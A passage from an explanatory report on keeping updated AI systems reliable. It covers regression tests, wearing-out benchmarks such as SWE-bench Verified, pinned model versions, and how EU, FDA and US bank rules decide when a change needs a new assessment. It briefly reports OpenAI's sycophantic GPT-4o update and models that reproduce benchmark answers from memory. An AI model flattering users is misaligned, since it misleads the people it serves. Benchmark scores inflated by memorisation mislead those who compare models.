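A small outside test would have done no better at first. With 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers, a test of 200 questions would reach them fewer than twice on average. Even if every misrouted answer were wrong, accuracy would drop by less than one percentage point. At 16%, the test would reach them about 32 times. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so the firm should start a new conversation for each test question. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use.

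A comparable case followed in spring 2026. Users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three changes in the product around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the assistant faster.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once after a session had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every later turn, so the assistant seemed forgetful.
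- On 16 April, it added an instruction to write less. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop.

The idle-session bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce inside Anthropic. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected, so probes sent directly to the model would have missed the bug. The firm should therefore also run its regression questions through the finished website, and include some conversations that a resident leaves and resumes after lunch.

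All three accounts come from the companies concerned, and outsiders cannot check details such as Anthropic's claim that it never reduces quality because of high demand. The accounts are more convincing where the companies admit mistakes, and both companies say user feedback helped reveal the problem. The council would get the same help from a button that lets residents report a wrong answer.

### Why test questions wear out

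A regression check relies on fixed cases, which become less informative with age. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems released in August 2024, is a well-documented example. Each problem comes from open-source software, and a model has to repair the program so that hidden tests pass. Developers widely used the results to compare models.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve reliably. Of these, 59.4% had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. These 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed only them would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for real progress. Models from OpenAI,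 Anthropic and Google could also reproduce details of some problems or their published solutions from memory, so a higher score might only mean that a model had seen the answers.

Epoch AI, a research group that tests models, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The group had previously estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems contained errors. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software that runs the test, including the tools and token limits, and scores rose significantly. Its default chart leaves out the older results because an increase from those to the newer ones could come from the test software instead of the models.

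OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after finding that 30% of the tasks were broken.

The benefits assistant's test questions will also become less reliable over time for other reasons. Benefit rules change, so last year's correct verdict may now be wrong. Each time the firm adjusts the assistant's instructions until it passes a question it had failed, the score becomes a worse guide to how it handles questions outside the test. If the questions appear online, the next language model may train on them when the old one did not, which would favour the new model in a comparison.

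The firm can keep a core of unchanged questions for comparing versions and replace a quarter of the others each year with recent ones from residents. It should run the current assistant on both the outgoing and the incoming questions. If the assistant scores 92% on the outgoing questions and 87% on the incoming ones, the new questions are five points harder, and the firm won't mistake the lower score for a decline in the assistant. The council should also hold back some questions that the firm never sees.

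### What pinned versions and notice periods secure

Many suppliers let customers pin a version by requesting a dated model name instead of a general one that leads to the latest release. Pinning can work well. Chauvin and colleagues monitored a GPT-4o version dated August 2024 and detected no change between June and December 2025.

A pinned version protects the firm from planned updates if the supplier keeps its promise. It does not protect against serving faults, such as Anthropic's in 2025, which occurred under unchanged model names. It covers only the language model, so the firm can still break the assistant by editing a prompt. The supplier also controls which model the name refers to, as Together AI's redirected requests show. The lender has stronger pinning because it keeps the classifier's file on its own machines, as the firm could with an open-weight model.

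A firm that stays on an old version avoids new faults but also misses repairs. Suppliers retire old models, so the firm eventually has to upgrade, and if it has skipped three releases, it has to absorb all their changes at once. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI maintained its snapshots for only a few months in 2023.

A notice period gives the firm time to run its regression check before the switch, but only if both versions are available during that time. Suppose the check takes two weeks, fixing the instructions takes two more, and repeating the check and getting the council's approval takes another two. With 30 days' notice, the firm would have to switch to a version it had not finished testing or take the assistant offline. It should ask for at least two months' notice, and for the old version to stay available for a few weeks after the switch. OpenAI could restore the earlier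 GPT-4o in about a day because it still had that version, and the firm can switch back only while its supplier keeps the old model running.

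## Deciding when a change needs a new assessment

A regression check may show that an update would give 40 residents a wrong answer and 40 others a right one. Somebody still has to decide whether the update may go live and whether the old version's test results count as evidence for the new one. AI Verify leaves both decisions to a procedure that each company designs. Regulators of drug factories, high-risk AI, medical devices and banks have tried four approaches that are more definite.

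| Approach | What triggers a new assessment | Evidence | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing the model (draft EU rules for drug factories) | Any change to the model, the system or the process around it, unless the manufacturer can justify not retesting | Test results against criteria set beforehand | The manufacturer, subject to inspection | Shuts out systems that keep learning or vary their answers |
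| Reassessment after a substantial modification (EU AI Act) | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose | A new conformity assessment | The provider, for most uses in Annex III | Providers judge their own changes under a vague definition |
| Advance approval (US medical devices) | A change outside the approved plan | The tests listed in the plan | The regulator approves the plan and the manufacturer applies it | The regulator approves versions that do not exist yet |
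| Continuing validation (US banks) | Whatever the bank's own policy says | Validation and monitoring results | The bank | The guidance is not enforceable |

### Freezing the model

A draft annex on AI to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice for drugs went out for consultation in July 2025. The text is in *Annex 22*, published by PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates. It covers models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as a model that decides from a photograph whether to reject a vial.

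Under the draft, a model used in critical applications must be static, so its parameters can't change during use, and deterministic, so identical inputs always produce identical outputs. In these applications, manufacturers should not use language models or models that keep learning. For less critical work, they may use a language model if qualified staff are responsible for ensuring its outputs are suitable.

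A manufacturer can still replace a frozen model. It must document any change to the model, the system, the process or the physical objects that the model examines, evaluate whether to retest, and fully justify a decision not to. A new type of vial could therefore lead to a retest even if the software is unchanged. This is sensible because the old test results came from photographs of the old vials.

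The draft is also unusually strict about testing. People who have seen the test data should not train the model unless they work with a colleague who hasn't seen it. To pass, the model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a manufacturer replacing human inspectors has to know how many faulty vials they missed.

The better reason for PIC/S to exclude language models is that the manufacturer must describe all common and rare variations in the input. This is feasible for photographs of vials on a production line, but hardly for questions that people type in their own words. PIC/S instead bases the exclusion on its requirements for static and deterministic models. That reasoning is weaker, since software such as Detent can now make a language model's output repeat exactly on one installation.

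The annex was still a draft in August 2026, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), a software company that serves drug makers, and the final version may be looser. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that many respondents to the consultation opposed a categorical ban on particular technologies and preferred rules that depend on the risk of each use. It also reports that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) is now reassessing the exclusion. The first topic in the EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), for a meeting on 30 June, was how regulators could allow adaptive and probabilistic models.

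### Reassessment after a substantial modification

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Retraining that the provider planned in the first assessment therefore does not qualify, and neither does an unplanned change to the colour of a button.

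Article 43(4) repeats the exemption for planned changes, applying it specifically to systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A lender that retrains its classifier only once a quarter may be unsure whether the classifier "continues to learn", but this hardly matters here because the general definition of substantial modification already excludes planned changes.

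The word "affects" is harder to interpret. It could cover any modification that changes accuracy or robustness, including an improvement, or only one that might make the system non-compliant. The narrower reading seems more sensible, since otherwise every repair would require a new assessment. But even under that reading, the provider has to test the new version to find out whether it still complies, and that testing is much of the work of a reassessment.

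The exemption for planned changes has a larger gap. For credit scoring, the provider, here the lender, carries out its own conformity assessment, so it both writes and approves the list of planned changes. The documentation must describe the changes in detail, but no outsider has to read it before the classifier goes live. A lender could describe the changes so broadly that almost any later version would be covered.

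CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a think-tank report from June 2026, notes that the Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission's draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk also touch on modification. Datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that a deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's duties. A council that added its own eligibility calculator to a high-risk assistant could therefore become responsible for the conformity of the whole product.

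A rule that depends on changes to the product also misses systems that fail because they are used in a new setting. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the AI Act assumes a system has clear limits at release and a fairly stable level of risk afterwards. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic had an AI agent run an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in the company's offices. At the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Nobody had modified it between the two offices, so a test for substantial modification would not have triggered a new assessment.

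### Approval of changes in advance

A manufacturer can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise future changes to a medical device along with the device by submitting a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. Congress put this power into law in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

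A plan has three parts. The right-hand column shows what the lender might write if it had to produce one.

| Part | What it contains | The lender's version |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Refit the classifier every quarter on the latest two years of repayment records, with the same fields and the same type of model |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will manage data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks | Test on 5,000 applications the developers have never seen. Accuracy may be at most one point below the original version's, or three points for self-employed applicants |
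| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol controls the risks | Newer records reflect current rents. They cover only approved applicants, so retraining may repeat wrongful refusals |

If a retrained version fails the protocol, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use. A plan to "improve the algorithm as new techniques become available" would be too open-ended, because a reviewer couldn't tell what changes to expect or which tests would be relevant.

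Caption Guidance, software that guides medical staff as they take ultrasound images of the heart, was an early example. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, nearly three years before Congress acted. The authorisation included a plan for future modifications, which the FDA highlighted in its 2021 action plan on medical AI.

The FDA had listed about 1,000 AI-enabled devices when its final guidance appeared, and most of them had no such plan. To write one, a manufacturer has to know its next few changes well enough to specify tests for them, which is easier for a scheduled retraining than for a redesign. The manufacturer also needs reliable information from the device's use to know whether an update has worked.

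### Continuing validation by the user

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk. It made banks responsible for checking the models they use, including models they buy. It remained the main US guidance on the subject for fifteen years.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same text. Under the new guidance, a bank generally validates a model before first use, then monitors it and compares its outputs with what happened. If performance differs meaningfully from expectations, the bank considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. The people who challenge the model need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the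 standing to get it changed.

How often a bank validates a model depends on factors that include the model's purpose and how often and how much the model changes. *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, by the consultancy Patomak, notes that the agencies dropped their requirement for an annual review. Scheduled reviews catch the slow decline of a model that nobody has changed, so a bank that stops annual reviews needs monitoring good enough to replace them.

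The guidance also covers purchased models. Even if a vendor refuses to disclose its code or data, the bank should understand the model's design and performance and keep checking that it is accurate and suitable. In an urgent case, a bank may use a model before it finishes validation, but it should explain the limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

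This guidance is not compulsory. The Federal Reserve states that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, although supervisors can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The guidance is aimed mostly at organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a bank could manage that risk well and still treat applicants badly, because an applicant whom a classifier wrongly refuses may cost the bank very little. Laws such as those on discrimination in lending have to cover that harm.

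The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because, according to a footnote, they are new and changing fast. Banks should use their existing risk management to guide the controls for these tools. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of AI. An opinion piece in American Banker argues that banks are still responsible for governing the excluded tools, which is correct, but they have little guidance on how to do so.

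The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its bank examiners, which calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order. The OCC (2026) describes the framework as more applicable to generative AI and agents than to the conventional models in the April guidance. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change. It may adapt its checks to outputs that vary and to outside models that their suppliers update continuously. It may also monitor for rare, harmful events as well as average performance. These practices are optional because the framework sets no expectations for banks.

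### How ten approved updates can lose ten points

Any of these approaches can fail if each update has to be only nearly as good as the one before. If the council accepts a loss of one point each time, ten updates can take the benefits assistant from 91% accuracy to 81%. With a tolerance of $m$ and $a_t$ for the accuracy of version $t$, the rule is

$$a_t \ge a_{t-1} - m,$$

which guarantees only that $a_k \ge a_0 - km$ after $k$ updates.

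Researchers who design drug trials call this problem biocreep. Regulators may approve a new drug after a trial shows that it is not much worse than an existing one. If each later drug is compared only with the one approved before it, the small losses may add up until a new drug is little better than a placebo.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) applied the idea to medical AI in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*. They treated the approval of updates as a long series of statistical tests and simulated several policies. Accuracy regularly declined under simple policies that did not control how errors accumulate. To control these errors, they designed one policy that limits the expected number of bad approvals and another that limits bad approvals as a proportion of all approvals. Both limited the decline in accuracy without blocking many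 real improvements.

The controls work partly by rationing the risk of approving an unacceptable update. Suppose the council runs each test so that an unacceptable update has a 5% chance of passing. If it receives ten unacceptable updates, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Feng and colleagues' policies set an initial allowance for such errors. Each test uses up some of the allowance, and each update that passes restores some. A developer who keeps submitting poor updates therefore has little allowance left for later tests. The policies' guarantees assume that the patient population and the source of the data stay the same, which is a safe assumption for few deployed systems.

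A simpler remedy is to compare every update with the version that the council originally approved:

$$a_t \ge a_0 - m.$$

The total loss can't exceed $m$, apart from errors in measurement, no matter how many updates follow. US law has a similar rule for medical devices. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If that earlier device has changed under a predetermined plan, they must compare the new device with the version that the FDA cleared before those changes.

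If each update is compared only with the original version, an update can undo earlier improvements and still pass. For example, if the first update raises the assistant's accuracy to 95%, the second could reduce it to 90% and pass. The council could instead compare each update with the best version so far, but the firm should run that version again on the same new questions as the update, because the best score is usually partly luck. If ten equally good versions with a true accuracy of 91% each take a test of 1,000 fresh questions, the highest score will be about 92.4% on average. A limit one point below that is 91.4%, so most equally good updates would fail.

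Changes outside the assistant also complicate the comparison. After a reform of housing benefit, the original version might get only 84% of current questions right. An update that scores 83.5% would be within a point of the original but far below the accuracy the council approved. The council therefore also needs a fixed minimum, such as 88% on current questions. A minimum also helps when the supplier has withdrawn the original language model, because the firm can't test the original version on current questions and has only its stored answers to old ones.

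Small tests make all these rules unreliable. Suppose two versions give different results on 8% of questions, and the firm tests them on 1,000. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.9 points. If the firm looks only at the measured drop and allows up to one point, an update that is really two points worse has a 13% chance of passing. If the firm must show with 95% confidence that the drop is under one point, an update exactly as good as the original has only a 30% chance of passing. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 5,000 questions.

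### Retraining the credit classifier

Suppose the lender retrains its classifier in October. Overall accuracy falls from 91.0% to 90.6%, within the lender's tolerance, but accuracy for self-employed applicants falls from 84% to 78%. Only the AI Act would apply to the lender directly, but the other approaches can be applied to the same facts.

The PIC/S rules for drug factories would suit the classifier well, because it is static between retrainings and gives the same score for the same form. Retraining counts as a change to the model, and since it alters every parameter, the lender could hardly justify skipping tests of the new version. PIC/S also asks manufacturers to divide the inputs into subgroups where relevant, and allows separate pass marks for them. If the lender treated self-employed applicants as a subgroup, it would probably find the six-point drop. But it would need fresh test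 applications every quarter, and their outcomes take a year to arrive.

Under the AI Act, whether the lender needs a new assessment depends on what it wrote in its first one. If it planned quarterly retraining and limited the loss for any group to three points, the October version falls outside the plan. The drop also affects the accuracy that Article 15 requires, so the change is probably a substantial modification. If the plan covered only overall accuracy, the lender can release the version without a new assessment. It must still meet the high-risk requirements, but nothing prompts it to look again at self-employed applicants.

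This could also determine whether the high-risk rules apply at all. Systems already on the market before the exemption's cut-off date are exempt until their design changes significantly, and a recital to the AI Act treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A lender that planned its retraining in advance could therefore argue that its system remains exempt for years. However, the plan would have to be part of a conformity assessment, which the lender never had to make.

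Under an FDA-style plan, the lender would have to stop, because the example protocol allows a drop of at most three points for self-employed applicants and the October version drops six. This plan improves on the AI Act because a reviewer has read the protocol and could have required that limit if the lender had left it out.

A bank following the US guidance would decide for itself how much to check. Its validators might examine the retrained version closely, or they might treat it as minor because it is a routine quarterly update and check only the overall figure. Good validators would find the drop, but no outside rule would require them to look for it.

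The answer would change under all four approaches if the lender also added a new input, such as the applicant's bank transactions. The original tests would provide little evidence about that input, and the example plan allows only existing inputs. The lender would have to retest under the drug-factory rules and seek a new approval under the FDA's rules. A bank should validate the classifier more fully, and under the AI Act it would be hard to argue that the addition was planned.

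### A new language model under the benefits assistant

Suppose the supplier of the assistant's language model gives 30 days' notice that it will replace the model with a new version. The firm tests the new version and finds that its average accuracy is unchanged but it gives more wrong answers about disability benefits.

A rule like the draft annex would ban the assistant if advice on benefits counted as critical, and would otherwise require qualified staff to take responsibility for the outputs. A benefits officer might then have to approve every answer before the resident saw it, which would largely defeat the purpose of an assistant that answers at midnight. The firm also cannot freeze the model, because the supplier decides when to withdraw the old version.

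Under the AI Act, the firm's first difficulty is deciding whether the assistant is high-risk. If it is, the firm has to judge whether the new language model is a substantial modification. It could have planned for "a newer model from the same supplier that passes our regression test". That plan describes the required performance but not the change itself, because the firm can't know how the supplier will train its next model. A regulator could reasonably reject it as too open-ended. If so, the worse answers on disability benefits would probably require a new assessment, which the firm would have 30 days to complete.

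An FDA-style plan makes the same problem harder, because reviewers want the plan to describe specific modifications. The firm could more easily get advance approval for changes it controls, such as adding new pages to the rule store. The supplier could describe its own future changes much better than the firm could, but it is not applying for approval and may not want to reveal them.

The April US bank guidance would not cover the assistant, because the assistant runs on generative AI. The OCC's framework for examiners fits the assistant better than any of the other rules. Its advice on outside models that change continuously applies to the firm, and its attention to rare, harmful events would cover a wrong appeal deadline. But the framework is not binding on banks, and it would not bind a council that borrowed it.

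If the supplier changes the model without telling the firm, none of the four approaches triggers a new assessment until someone notices the change. The firm may have a legal duty to reassess from the day of the change, but it can act on that duty only if its own probes detect a difference. Contract clauses that require the supplier to announce changes, and regular tests of the finished website, therefore matter more here than the exact definition of a substantial modification.

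### Blocked fixes and untested versions

Requiring a new assessment for every change can delay the repair of a known fault. Suppose the assistant misinforms 30 residents a week about part-time study. The firm has a repair ready, but a full reassessment takes six weeks, during which 180 people get the wrong answer. Releasing the repair immediately might break something else. Suppose the new fault would produce 200 wrong answers a week and take the firm four weeks to find and reverse, for a total of 800. Waiting is then better only if the chance of a new fault is above 180/800, or 22.5%.

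Slow assessments also encourage firms to save up changes and release them together, which makes faults harder to trace. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o combined several changes in this way. For both reasons, requiring the same assessment for a corrected sentence in the rule store as for a new language model will probably make the assistant worse.

Opponents of advance approval reply that developers are poor judges of which changes are small. The GPT-4o update and Anthropic's instruction to make Claude Code write less both did more damage than the companies had expected. An approved plan would not necessarily have caught either problem, since its tests cover only the failures that the people who wrote it thought of. The GPT-4o update might well have passed tests of accuracy and user approval, because the company's own tests looked good.

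Under advance approval, each new version has to pass the tests in the plan, and the regulator has approved those tests, so it is a little unfair to say that untested systems get through. However, the regulator has not seen the results. That is reasonable for a narrow change with a measurable outcome, such as refitting the lender's classifier with the same fields, but much less so for a new language model, which can change in ways that no list of tests anticipates. The objection is strongest against the AI Act's exemption for planned changes, because a provider that assesses itself can approve both the plan and the results.

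The lender's plan should therefore go to someone outside the company, even where the law does not require it. The council can handle urgent repairs much as the US guidance lets banks use a model before validation is complete. The firm would correct the page on part-time study at once, run the questions on that subject and on appeal deadlines the same day, and finish the full regression check within a week. It would keep the old version ready in case the check failed. The firm could not use a new language model before the checks were complete unless the old one had become unsafe or unavailable.

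Advance approval should also expire. The lender's protocol might suit the next four retrainings but miss a kind of applicant who appears in the third year. If approval expires after two years, an outside reviewer has to compare the current classifier with the original and decide whether the same tests are still appropriate.
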